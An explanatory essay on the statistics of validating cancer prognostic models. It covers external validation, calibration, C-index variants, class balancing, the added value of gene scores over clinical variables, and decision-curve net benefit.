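In *Identification of a 9-gene autophagy-related signature for predicting prognosis*, Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) built a breast cancer score from genes involved in autophagy, the process by which cells digest their own components. In 1,083 TCGA patients, the high-risk half died at 2.28 times the rate of the low-risk half. In 102 patients from GSE20685, the hazard ratio was 1.49 (P = 0.141), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.5. They call the score "robust", although that interval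 includes 1, which would mean no difference in death rate.

The claim of robustness rests mainly on an AUC of 0.740 for one-year survival. Few people with breast cancer die within a year of diagnosis, so this figure depends on a few patients. If five of the 102 patients had died by then, the confidence interval would run from about 0.52 to 0.96.

The outside cohort, GSE20685, was probably not independent either. The researchers had screened their genes in Kaplan-Meier Plotter, using an option that tries many cut-offs for each gene and keeps the most significant one. *Metastasis-initiating cells induce and exploit a fibroblast niche to fuel malignant colonization*, an earlier study that used the tool, lists GSE20685 among the ten datasets behind its overall survival analysis for breast cancer. If the tool's datasets had not changed, the researchers had chosen their genes partly using data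 from the same patients as the external test.

The six-gene lung cancer score by Ma and colleagues gave more favourable results. With the TCGA coefficients unchanged, patients in the high-risk half died at a higher rate in both GSE72094 (hazard ratio 2.29, 1.56 to 3.38) and GSE31210 (5.19, 1.49 to 18.07). The first estimate is useful evidence, but the second is so imprecise that it shows little more than the direction of the effect. Ma and colleagues split each cohort at its own median, so the tests support the ranking but not a cut-off that a clinic could apply. Scores based on glycolysis and hypoxia genes ranked patients better than theirs did.

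### When cohorts use different labels

An external test can give a misleading result even if the model and the patients are well matched, because the two datasets may define the outcome differently. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with breast cancer subtypes. METABRIC has six subtype labels, including claudin-low, a group with low activity of certain cell-adhesion genes. TCGA uses the five PAM50 subtypes, which do not include claudin-low.

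Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on 958 METABRIC patients and applied it to 987 TCGA patients. It labelled 75 of them claudin-low, and all 75 predictions counted as errors because TCGA has no such label. Without retraining the classifier, they then restricted it to the five PAM50 subtypes, so that each of these 75 patients received the most probable remaining label.

| Cohort | Accuracy with six labels | Accuracy with five labels |
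|---|---|---|
| TCGA | 73.76% | 79.74% |
| GSE21653 | 63.16% | 68.42% |

In TCGA the difference is 59 patients. The classifier had not improved, so anyone comparing hospitals without considering the labels would have wrongly attributed a difference in record-keeping to the classifier.

The unrestricted accuracy of 73.76% in TCGA was also almost identical to the 73.8% on METABRIC's own test patients, because two differences between the cohorts happened to cancel out. TCGA lacks the claudin-low label, which lowered the accuracy, but it also has more luminal A tumours and fewer classes to confuse, which raised it. A reader who saw only the two accuracies could reasonably have concluded that the classifier transferred without loss.

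Merged labels do more damage than absent ones. In a simulation where one cohort recorded luminal B tumours as luminal A, accuracy was 79.4%, which looks acceptable, but reconciling the labels raised it by 12 points. Liu and colleagues also tried to detect missing labels from the predictions alone, but none of their methods was reliable when the patient mix also differed. Researchers need to take the list of labels from the cohort's documentation, because taking it from the test patients' labels would leak information about the answers.

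Endpoint definitions can differ between the training and external cohorts. One dataset may count all deaths and another only deaths from the cancer, and one hospital may count new primary tumours as recurrences while another does not. Researchers should report both definitions and, where the records allow, recode one to match the other before computing any score.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ranking patients by survival transfers between cohorts better than subtype accuracy does. Their survival model had a C-index of 0.598 in METABRIC, 0.577 in TCGA and 0.584 in GSE21653. These values are similar, but all are close to 0.5, the level expected by chance, so the C-index had little room to fall in a new cohort.

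### Reading a drop, or the lack of one

If performance drops in a new cohort, researchers can first estimate how much of the drop comes from case mix. Suppose two patients' scores differ by d on the log-hazard scale. If the model is correct, the higher-risk patient dies first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Averaging this over all pairs gives the C-index that a correct model would achieve in that cohort. In a simple example, every pair of development patients differs by 1.0 and every pair in the new cohort by 0.5. The expected C-index is then 0.73 in the development cohort and 0.62 in the new one. If the observed C-index in the new cohort is 0.58, case mix explains 0.11 of the 0.15 drop. The other 0.04 must come from chance, optimism, measurement or a different endpoint.

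A second check is to test an established predictor, such as stage, on the same data. In GSE13507, stage predicted death very strongly, so faulty survival records cannot explain why the gene score failed. If stage had also failed, the cohort would have been suspect.

Researchers can also refit the model with the same genes in the new cohort to help diagnose poor performance. If the refitted model works well in cross-validation but the locked model does not work well there, the genes carry prognostic information but the original coefficients do not suit the new patients or equipment. The refitted model needs its own external test.

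A result with no drop in performance deserves the same scrutiny, because shared patients, a more varied cohort or chance in a small sample can all keep performance up. Alqarni and colleagues' head and neck signature, for example, ranked patients better in the external cohort than it did in cross-validation, but the external confidence interval is too wide to show that it works better elsewhere. The most persuasive result is a similar C-index in several cohorts with at least 100 events each, made up of patients for whom doctors would use the test.

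### Whether validation is ever finished

The covid-19 model in Riley and colleagues' simulation illustrates why Ben Van Calster and colleagues titled their paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Its developers used data from 66,705 patients in 260 hospitals and tested it on 8,239 others in London, where the C-index was 0.77 (0.76 to 0.78) and calibration was close to perfect. Few models have a better test, but Riley and colleagues still call for another because vaccines and other interventions have since changed the patients and their care.

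A more radical proposal is to replace external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test periodically. The results then apply directly to the patients the model will affect.

For most genomic scores, though, a single hospital has too few events. Suppose a hospital operates on 60 patients with stage I lung adenocarcinoma a year, and 20% of them relapse or die within five years. Each year's patients produce 12 events, so reaching 100 takes more than eight years of patients and then another five years of follow-up, by which time treatment will have changed. Local testing suits the covid-19 model much better, because that model predicts what happens during a hospital stay.

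Also, if many hospitals ran small local tests of a useless score, a few would find an association by chance and might adopt it.

Testing every model on the same fixed set of external cohorts, with the same endpoint and performance measure, avoids these problems. It allows fair comparisons between rival scores and can eliminate a weak one before any hospital pays for an assay. However, the cohorts age, and developers gradually adapt their models to them, as they have with TCGA.

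Scores built on TCGA should first be tested unchanged in external cohorts. The bladder and oral cancer scores failed this test, so testing them again locally would not have helped any hospital. A score that passes still needs checking in the hospitals that adopt it. Hospitals that use the same locked model and assay can pool their patients to reach enough events, and compare their results to see whether any hospital differs from the rest.

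## Checking calibration and the gain over clinical variables

A score that ranks patients well in several outside cohorts can still give them the wrong probabilities or add nothing to what a doctor already knows from their age and stage.

### Three models with the same C-index

Suppose a risk score divides a new cohort of 3,000 patients into three groups of 1,000, and everyone completes five years of follow-up. The table compares three models that rank the groups in the same order. All figures are illustrative.

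| | Deaths within five years | Accurate model | Model with doubled risks | Overfitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-score group | 51 (5.1%) | 5.1% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Middle group | 100 (10.0%) | 10.0% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| High-score group | 191 (19.1%) | 19.1% | 36.2% | 25.4% |
| Total deaths | 342 | 342 | 667 | 342 |
| C-index at five years | | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
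| Calibration slope | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.100 |

The model with doubled risks has the right coefficients but assumes a baseline five-year survival of 80% when the true figure is 90%. If doctors offered chemotherapy to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, the accurate model would select only the high-score group, while the model with doubled risks would also select the 1,000 patients in the middle group, whose true risk is 10%.

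The observed-to-expected ratio is the observed risk divided by the average predicted risk, so a value below 1 means that the model overestimates risk on average. In a cohort with censoring, researchers calculate the observed risk as one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival. To get that estimate, they take the share of patients still under observation who survived each date on which a patient died, and multiply these shares. The ratio is 1.00 for the overfitted model because its errors in the low-risk and high-risk groups cancel out.

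A calibration slope below 1 indicates that a model's predictions are too extreme. To calculate the slope, researchers fit a Cox model in the new cohort with the old model's score as the only variable. The score's coefficient is the slope. It doesn't reveal whether predicted risks are all double the observed ones, so a study also needs to report how the average predicted risk compares with the observed risk.

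A model can rank patients very well and still have a poor calibration slope. *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model of five-year breast cancer mortality with an AUC of 0.967 in 380 test patients. The calibration slope for this yes-or-no outcome was 0.305 and the intercept was −0.376. If both come from one logistic regression, as is usual, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 57%, and a predicted 10% to about 26%. The paper calls the calibration acceptable, partly because the average gap between predicted and observed risks was only 0.055. That average can be small even when a few extreme predictions are far off, as long as most predictions are close.

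### Calibration plots and the Brier score

A calibration plot shows at which predicted risks a model is inaccurate. Researchers choose a time, such as five years, divide patients into groups by predicted risk, and plot each group's Kaplan-Meier risk against its average prediction. Points below the diagonal mean the model overestimates risk. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends a smooth curve fitted to all the patients, which does not depend on how researchers divide them into groups. It also advises expecting some miscalibration in any external cohort, and more if the patients or outcome definitions differ greatly from those in the development data.

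The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for death and 0 for survival, so lower is better. Giving all 3,000 patients the average risk of 11.4% would score 0.101. The model with doubled risks scores 0.112, which is worse than using no model, even though its C-index is 0.65.

The integrated Brier score averages this error over the whole follow-up period. It reflects both ranking and calibration, so a poor score could come from either. It also depends on how common the event is. If every patient is assigned the average risk, the Brier score is 0.09 when 10% of patients die and 0.25 when half do. Researchers should therefore compare a model's score with that of the Kaplan-Meier estimate for the same patients, not with a score from another cancer.

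### Ranking measures when follow-up is short

A test used at the first visit after surgery usually predicts survival to a fixed horizon, such as five years. Among pairs of one patient who died before that horizon and one who outlived it, the time-dependent AUC is the share that the model ranks correctly. The C-index instead pools pairs from the whole follow-up period.

Researchers have to account for patients who are censored before the horizon. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients die in the first year and 20 are censored at its end. Of the remaining 50, 15 die in the second year.

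| Treatment of the 20 censored patients | Two-year risk |
|---|---|
| Count them as survivors | 45% |
| Leave them out | 56% |
| Weight the patients who stayed | 51% |

The third figure matches the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Only 50 of the 70 patients who survived the first year stayed under observation, so each of the 50 counts as 70/50 = 1.4 people. *Combining Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Models* (2020) used weights like these to calculate the observed-to-expected ratio, AUC and Brier score.

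The usual C-index, Harrell's, has a related problem. It ignores any pair in which the patient with the shorter follow-up was censored, so early deaths dominate it when censoring is heavy. For example, a study might have 100 pairs whose first death comes in year one and 100 whose first death comes in year four, with no patients censored in the first year and half censored by the fourth. A pair counts only if both patients are still under observation when the first death occurs, so all 100 early pairs count but only 25 of the later ones do.

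| | Early pairs ranked correctly | Late pairs ranked correctly | C-index without censoring | Harrell's C-index | Uno's C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model good at early deaths | 80% | 55% | 0.675 | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| Steady model | 70% | 70% | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Harrell's C-index can favor the wrong model in a comparison. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) notes that censoring shifts the index by a different amount for each model, so the shift does not usually cancel when researchers subtract one value from the other.

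Uno's version gives each pair a weight of 1/G(t)², where t is the time of the first death and G(t) is the probability of not yet being censored at t. G is squared because both patients must still be under observation. Here G is 0.5 in year four, so each late pair counts four times. If G were 0.1, each pair would count 100 times, and a few patients could decide the result. Researchers therefore leave out pairs whose first death comes after a chosen time. The weights also assume that censoring is unrelated to prognosis.

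When a model predicts recurrence, deaths from other causes need to be handled separately. If 20 of 100 patients die of heart attacks in the first year and 16 of the other 80 relapse in the second, the two-year risk of recurrence is 16%. Treating the deaths as censored raises the estimate to 20%. Steyerberg and other members of the STRATOS initiative, a network of statisticians, have published performance measures that account for such competing events, with R code.

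### Recalibrating the baseline risk

Researchers can often correct a wrong average risk with little work. For the model with doubled risks, they find the baseline survival at which the average prediction equals the observed risk of 11.4%. This changes the baseline from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers the three groups' predictions from 10.5%, 20.0% and 36.2% to 5.1%, 10.0% and 19.1%. For the overfitted model, they multiply the scores by the slope of 0.5, then re-estimate the baseline.

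*Development and validation of resource-driven risk prediction models* reports this kind of correction for models of kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes. In a Welsh cohort, the models' calibration slopes were 1.02 to 1.03, but their observed-to-expected ratios were about 0.80. Updating the five-year baseline survival brought the ratios close to 1 and reduced the overestimate of risk in the highest-risk tenth from more than 8 percentage points to about 2.

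PREDICT, a widely used breast cancer tool, was first developed using data from UK patients diagnosed from 1999 to 2003, and a later version, 2.1, overestimated mortality. According to *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five Year Survival Prognostic Models* (2025), PREDICT's developers then updated it using data from patients diagnosed between 2000 and 2017, and the new version's predicted mortality was within 10% of the observed figure.

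Recalibration can't change how a score ranks patients or correct individual gene coefficients. When a score has lost its link with the outcome, recalibration gives everyone nearly the same risk. The bladder cancer score's hazard ratio per standard deviation was 1.30 in TCGA and about 1.06 outside it, which implies a calibration slope of roughly 0.2.

Many genomic papers publish only coefficients, so other researchers can test a score's slope and ranking but not its absolute risks. *External validation of a Cox prognostic model* (Royston and Altman, 2013) describes how to test a Cox model, depending on how much information about it has been published.

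### Labelling patients as dead or alive

Two choices made before fitting can also distort predicted risks, and one recent study made both. In *Explainable AI for Predicting Mortality Risk in Metastatic Cancer*, Nalela and colleagues (2026) used MSK-MET, a public dataset of 25,775 patients with 27 tumour types from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. They trained five kinds of classifier to separate patients who were alive at last follow-up from those who had died. The best was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Its AUC was 0.82 on 4,068 held-out patients.

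This label has no time horizon. Suppose two groups of patients both die at a rate of 20% a year, but the first is followed for one year and the second for four. By the end of follow-up, 20% of the first group and 59% of the second have died. A classifier would learn that the second group is at higher risk, although their annual risk is the same. Any variable that tracks the length of follow-up, such as the year of sequencing, would appear to predict death.

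Follow-up in the dataset seems to have varied a lot. The paper reports a median survival of 17.5 months in colorectal cancer, with an interquartile range of 10 to 30 months, but only 34% of these patients had died, so those figures are probably lengths of follow-up. A prediction of "dead at last follow-up" also has no clear meaning for a new patient, because the date of their last follow-up isn't yet known.

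Nalela and colleagues also ran a time-to-event analysis on all the original data that handled censoring properly. A Cox model had a C-index of 0.66, and an XGBoost model with a Cox-type objective reached 0.70. These figures are a better guide to prognostic value than the AUC of 0.82, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for them and describes no held-out patients for this analysis. It also reports survival at 80 months of about 30% with metastatic disease and 80% without, based on 10,169 patients in each group. That count cannot be right, since the five largest cancer types alone include 12,681 patients with metastatic disease.

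### Balancing the classes

Before training the classifiers, Nalela and colleagues removed patients until 10,169 living and 10,169 dead ones remained. Researchers often balance classes this way so that a classifier does not neglect the rarer outcome. In the five largest cancer types, 5,931 of 14,975 patients (40%) had died, which suggests that the team kept nearly all the dead patients and discarded about a third of the living ones.

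Discarding living patients at random raises the odds of death in the training data. If this cut the number of living patients from 15,606 to 10,169, the odds rose by a factor of 1.53 for every patient.

| Patient's true risk | Prediction after balancing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 39% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% |

The paper reports a calibration curve close to the diagonal, but the test patients came from the same balanced data. The curve therefore shows that the predictions suit a group in which half the patients have died, unlike the original cohort. Balancing also raises the share of predicted deaths that are correct. At a cut-off of 0.5, 74% of the patients whom XGBoost classified as dead had died. With the original proportion of deaths and the same error rates, about 64% would have.

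Dividing the predicted odds by 1.53 would undo this distortion. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that such a correction works after undersampling but not after SMOTE, which adds artificial patients to the rarer group and so also changes that group's characteristics. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) describes earlier research in which models trained on unaltered data were calibrated at least as well as those trained on balanced data, and standard recalibration did not fully correct the balanced models. It is simplest to keep the original mix of patients and, if the decision calls for it, lower the cut-off. The model also has not been tested on data from outside MSK-MET, so its calibration elsewhere is unknown.

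### Measuring what a score adds

A calibrated score can still add no prognostic information beyond the clinical variables. To check, developers first fit a baseline model with every prognostic variable that doctors routinely have. They then fit a second model with the same variables plus the score, and test both on the same held-out patients. The result to report is the difference in C-index and in Brier score, with a confidence interval for each difference. Developers can obtain these intervals by resampling the test patients and recalculating both models' results each time. Separate intervals for the two models are a poor substitute, because they can overlap even if the second model does better in almost every resample.

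A gene score can have a small p-value and still add little to the predictive accuracy of the clinical variables. Suppose the clinical variables alone give a C-index of 0.69, and a gene score unrelated to them has a hazard ratio of 1.30 per standard deviation. With 200 deaths, the score's p-value would be about 0.0002, but adding the score would raise the C-index only to about 0.70.

A weak clinical baseline makes any score look useful. In breast cancer, the baseline is weaker because TCGA lacks tumour grade, and a baseline with age alone would be worse. Treatment variables can make the baseline look too strong, because they can reveal the outcome. Wissel, Janakarajan and colleagues (2025) show in *SurvBoard* that radiotherapy was strongly associated with survival in TCGA's glioblastoma patients. Doctors may withhold radiotherapy from people they expect to die soon, so the variable may partly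 reflect the doctor's prognosis.

### Clinical and molecular data in 18 cancers

Herrmann, Probst and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data*, made this comparison on 18 TCGA cohorts with 35 to 735 patients. Each cohort had up to 11 clinical variables and 80,000 to 103,000 molecular ones, covering gene expression, microRNA, mutations and copy number. They tested the methods with repeated five-fold cross-validation, using Uno's C-index and the integrated Brier score. The table shows some of the averages.

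| Method | Uno's C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Block forest (a random forest that samples each data type separately) | 0.620 | 0.174 |
| Cox model, clinical variables only | 0.618 | 0.175 |
| Boosted Cox model, clinical variables always included | 0.618 | 0.174 |
| Boosted Cox model, all variables treated alike | 0.552 | 0.175 |
| LASSO, all variables treated alike | 0.546 | 0.198 |
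| Kaplan-Meier estimate, no variables | 0.500 | 0.180 |

No method clearly outperformed the clinical variables alone. Block forest was ahead by 0.002 (p = 0.86), and even this small difference may be an overestimate, since its developers had chosen it from five variants partly on the same TCGA cohorts. The LASSO and the ordinary boosted model did badly because they kept almost no clinical variables. With so many candidates, some molecular variables look better than age or stage by chance. Developers can prevent this by exempting clinical variables from the penalty.

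The two measures also rank the methods differently. The ordinary boosted model has one of the lowest C-indices but matches the clinical model on the Brier score, while the LASSO's Brier score is worse than that of using no variables. Wissel and colleagues found a similar split across SurvBoard's 28 datasets. The neural network with the best average rank for ordering patients was among the worst for calibration. On METABRIC, a penalised linear model was the best calibrated but among the worst at ordering patients. When they moved models between cohorts of liver and pancreatic cancer patients, calibration worsened notably.

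Because the molecular variables far outnumber the patients, an obvious remedy is to compress them first. Le Goff, Guillemot and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer multi-omics joint dimension reduction leads to reliable and interpretable survival predictions*, tested 12 methods for doing this on the same 18 cohorts. Each method reduces the four kinds of molecular data to a short list of numbers per patient, typically up to ten, or ten per data type. Most of the methods do this without using survival data. A Cox model then combines those numbers with the clinical variables, and the researchers tested the models with nested cross-validation.

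With clinical variables included, the compression methods matched the clinical baseline in C-index, and some had significantly better Brier scores. Part of the benefit probably comes from compression alone, because a much simpler method that compressed each data type separately did about as well as the best of the 12. Without clinical variables, performance generally fell, and it did so consistently in melanoma and endometrial cancer. Le Goff and colleagues suggest that a melanoma's thickness and the depth to which an endometrial tumour grows into the womb's muscle are hard to infer from molecular data.

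The results differ greatly between cancers, which the averages do not show. The next table gives the C-index for clinical variables alone, then for the best method in each benchmark.

| Cancer | Deaths | Herrmann and colleagues | Le Goff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-grade glioma | 77 | 0.652 → 0.749 | 0.733 → 0.792 |
| Head and neck | 152 | 0.554 → 0.582 | 0.545 → 0.632 |
| Colon | 17 | 0.541 → 0.656 | 0.620 → 0.747 |
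| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 14 | 0.596 → 0.709 | 0.585 → 0.754 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 101 | 0.663 → 0.665 | 0.690 → 0.691 |
| Clear-cell kidney | 62 | 0.761, none better | 0.752 → 0.785 |
| Endometrium | 38 | 0.686, none better | 0.750 → 0.741 |

These gains are too high, because the table shows the best of the 20 methods in Le Goff's benchmark for each cancer, chosen after the results were known. If each method's result had a standard deviation of 0.03, this selection could add as much as 0.056 to the gain on average. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* calls this the winner's curse and proposes a bootstrap that accounts for the selection.

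The colon and leukaemia gains are especially doubtful. The colon cancer data include 17 deaths, so each test fold holds three or four. The clinical baseline scored 0.541 in one benchmark and 0.620 in the other, although the patients were the same. The benchmarks used different splits, and one reported the mean across folds while the other reported the median.

### A kidney cancer study and its "external" results

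Cattelani and Fortino (2026), in *Genetic algorithms for multi-omic feature selection*, looked for small sets of variables that predict survival in TCGA's clear-cell kidney cancer, lower-grade glioma and sarcoma cohorts. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random sets, keeps those that predict well with few variables, and combines and alters them over hundreds of rounds. The sets could include clinical variables, gene expression and microRNA, and could leave out any of these types.

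The study measures its "external" performance on the folds left out of the search in nested cross-validation, and all the patients came from TCGA. The results are therefore a fair internal test, but they don't show how well the model would perform at other hospitals or laboratories.

In kidney cancer, adding molecular variables raised the C-index substantially during the search, but in the left-out folds a few clinical variables alone performed just as well. The study's summary measure still favoured the combined approach. Cattelani and Fortino attribute this to the clinical-only search, which included a variable that ranked new patients worse than chance. A baseline of established variables chosen in advance, such as stage and grade, would have avoided this problem.

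### Where molecular data helped

Lower-grade glioma is the strongest case for molecular data. Both benchmarks found a gain there, and Cattelani and Fortino found that adding gene expression improved the C-index in the left-out folds over a range of set sizes. All three analyses used the same TCGA cohort, so they confirm the signal in those data but don't show that it will appear in other cohorts.

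The gain is biologically plausible. Le Goff and colleagues found that their glioma models had recovered known features of the disease, including protective *IDH1* mutations and the joint loss of parts of chromosomes 1 and 19. One model separated three established subtypes, the most aggressive of which resembles glioblastoma. Age and the tumour's appearance under a microscope only partly reveal these subtypes, so molecular data could improve predictions.

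Pathologists now test for *IDH* mutation and chromosome loss when they diagnose a glioma. Many models built on TCGA leave both out of the baseline, so a new expression score appears to add information that the doctor already has. A fair comparison uses a baseline that combines age, grade, *IDH* status and chromosome loss.

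## Judging whether predictions improve treatment decisions

Even a well-calibrated model that adds information beyond age, stage and grade helps patients only if it improves their treatment. To judge this, researchers need to know which treatment the model would guide and how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each patient who needs treatment.

### From a risk to a decision

Suppose a doctor is considering chemotherapy after surgery. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise relapse, and C the harm of treating one who would not. For a patient whose risk of relapse is r, treatment is worthwhile if r × B is greater than (1 − r) × C. The two are equal at the treatment threshold:

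p = C / (B + C)

The odds at the threshold, p/(1 − p), therefore equal C/B. A doctor with a threshold of 10% regards missing a relapse as nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes this judgement as typically subjective, varying between doctors and between patients.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that lowers the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. In people with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug prevents as many heart attacks as it causes side effects, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug lowered the relative risk by 20% instead, the threshold would be 5%.

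Patients' scores and outcomes cannot determine the threshold, because they contain no information about the harms of treatment. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* makes this point against "optimal" cut-offs calculated from such data. Splitting patients at their median score has the same flaw. If doctors acted on the split, they would treat half of the patients whether the treatment was a mild tablet or months of chemotherapy.

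### Calculating net benefit

Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold. Among n patients, they treat TP who would have relapsed (true positives) and FP who would not (false positives). The total benefit is TP × B − FP × C. Dividing by n and by B, and replacing C/B with the odds at the threshold, gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

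Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to treating five patients per 100 who would relapse and nobody else.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 150 would relapse without treatment. At a treatment threshold of 10% predicted risk, each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

| Strategy | Patients treated | Would relapse | Would not relapse | Net benefit |
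|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 0.056 |
| Clinical model | 520 | 128 | 392 | 0.084 |
| Genomic model | 500 | 130 | 370 | 0.089 |

The genomic model's net benefit is 0.130 − 0.370/9 = 0.089. If some patients are censored, researchers estimate the number of true positives by multiplying the number of patients selected for treatment by the Kaplan-Meier estimate of their risk. Here, 500 patients with a 26% risk give 130 true positives.

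The genomic model's net benefit is 0.0044 higher than the clinical model's. Per 1,000 patients, the genomic model finds two more relapses and leads to 22 fewer unnecessary treatments. Because each true positive is worth nine false positives, this is equivalent to 4.4 more true positives with no more false positives, or 40 fewer unnecessary treatments with no more relapses missed.

A new model's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. Compared with treating everyone, the genomic model's benefit is equivalent to 300 fewer unnecessary treatments, but the clinical model already provides 260 of that reduction without a laboratory test. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) advises comparing a new model with any established model that doctors already use.

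### Weighing the gain against the test

Testing 1,000 tumours would bring a gain equal to avoiding 40 unnecessary treatments, or one for every 25 tests. If each test cost $3,000, that would be $75,000 per treatment avoided, which might be worthwhile for a long and toxic course of chemotherapy but not for a cheap tablet.

Vickers and colleagues describe a way to include the burden of testing in net benefit. Researchers ask how many patients they would be willing to test, if the test were perfect, to find one true case, and subtract the reciprocal of that number. Someone willing to test 500 patients would subtract 0.002, leaving the genomic model ahead by 0.0024. Someone willing to test only 200 would subtract 0.005, making the clinical model the better choice. A test on tissue left over from surgery is easier to justify than one that needs a new biopsy.

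Failed tests reduce the gain further. If 8% of tests fail at random and doctors use the clinical model for those patients, the gain falls from 40 to 37 treatments per 1,000. If doctors instead treat everyone without a result, the gain falls to 16, and it disappears when 13% of tests fail. Results that arrive after treatment has to start have the same effect as failed tests.

### Decision curves and miscalibration

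Because people disagree about the threshold, researchers often show net benefit over a range of thresholds in a plot called a decision curve. The plot includes lines for treating everyone and treating nobody, and at any threshold the best strategy is the one with the highest line. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) mentions a genomic model assessed this way for deciding on radiotherapy after prostate surgery.

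Researchers should choose the range of thresholds before looking at the decision curve. In one example, Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk of aggressive cancer before having a prostate biopsy. Net benefit usually falls as the threshold rises, so choosing the threshold with the highest net benefit would favour a low one.

The three models from the discussion of calibration ranked the same 3,000 patients identically but gave them different risks, so comparing them shows how miscalibration affects the decision curve. The patients were in three groups of 1,000, with true five-year risks of 5.1%, 10.0% and 19.1%. The table gives each model's net benefit at three thresholds.

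| Strategy | Threshold 8% | Threshold 15% | Threshold 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Model with doubled risks | 0.037 | −0.004 | −0.012 |
| Overfitted model | 0.040 | 0.016 | −0.012 |
| Treat everyone | 0.037 | −0.042 | −0.136 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 15%, the model with doubled risks selects 2,000 patients, of whom 291 (14.6%) die. This rate is below the threshold, so treating nobody would be better. Hoessly shows that any model beats treating nobody only if the event rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold. It beats treating everyone only if the rate among the remaining patients is below the threshold.

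A model that underestimates risk can lead to worse decisions than treating everyone. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate biopsy model that did worse than biopsying all men at elevated risk, because it underestimated their risk of cancer.

Miscalibration can do harm even when a model does better than treating everyone or treating nobody. At a threshold of 8%, the overfitted model beats both strategies, but recalibration would raise its net benefit from 0.040 to 0.047. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration even when the decision curve looks favourable (*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*).

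Decision curves are also subject to optimism, so researchers should calculate them in external patients.

### High risk does not mean benefit from treatment

Net benefit gives the same credit for every true positive, however much the treatment helps that patient. The actual reduction in risk depends on the patient's risk without treatment, r, and the treatment's hazard ratio, HR:

absolute benefit = (1 − r)^HR − (1 − r)

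The next table applies this formula to three patients under three assumptions about a drug. The benefit is in percentage points.

| Risk without treatment | Same relative effect for all (HR 0.7) | Stronger effect at high scores (HR 1.0, 0.7, 0.5) | Weaker effect at high scores (HR 0.4, 0.7, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 15% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 7.9 | 13.7 | 0 |

Suppose the drug's side effects are as bad as an extra two percentage points of relapse risk. If the relative effect is the same for everyone or stronger at high scores, doctors should treat the patients with risks of 15% and 30%. If the effect is weaker at high scores, they should treat the patients with risks of 5% and 15%, because the drug would give the patient at highest risk only side effects.

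The risks without treatment are the same in all three columns, so a prognostic model tested in an untreated cohort would have the same C-index, calibration plot and decision curve for each column. Externally validating its predictions, even repeatedly, could not show which column is correct.

### Testing for an interaction

Researchers need to know whether the treatment's relative effect changes with the score. In the Cox model introduced earlier, the coefficient β3 measures this change, and the treatment-by-marker interaction test checks whether β3 differs from zero.

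Researchers often compare the treatment's effect in two subgroups instead, which can be misleading. Suppose a randomised trial has 200 deaths among patients with high scores and 200 among those with low scores, split about equally between the treatment arms.

| Group | Hazard ratio for treatment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| High score | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.79) |
| Low score | 0.85 (0.64 to 1.12) |

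These results don't establish that only high-score patients benefit, even though the effect is significant only in that group. The two confidence intervals overlap, and a test of the difference between the hazard ratios gives a p-value of 0.08. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 1,030 deaths, four times as many as detecting an overall treatment effect of the same size.

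*Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers* argues that a biomarker can guide the choice of treatment only if there is a qualitative interaction, in which the better treatment for some patients is the worse one for others. This requirement is sensible for choosing between two similar drugs but too strict for deciding whether to add a toxic drug, because the drug may help some patients too little to outweigh its side effects.

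A single-arm cohort, in which every patient receives the drug, cannot provide an interaction test. With z = 1 for everyone, the Cox model becomes

h(t|x) = h0(t) · exp(β2) · exp((β1 + β3)x)

The data determine only the sum β1 + β3. If that sum is −0.5, patients with high scores live longer on the drug than those with low scores. This could be because the drug works better for them (β1 = 0, β3 = −0.5) or because they would have lived longer on any treatment (β1 = −0.5, β3 = 0). IMvigor210, the bladder cancer cohort often used to test immunotherapy signatures, has this limitation. Comparing response rates doesn't help either, because patients with a good prognosis also respond more often to chemotherapy (*Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*).

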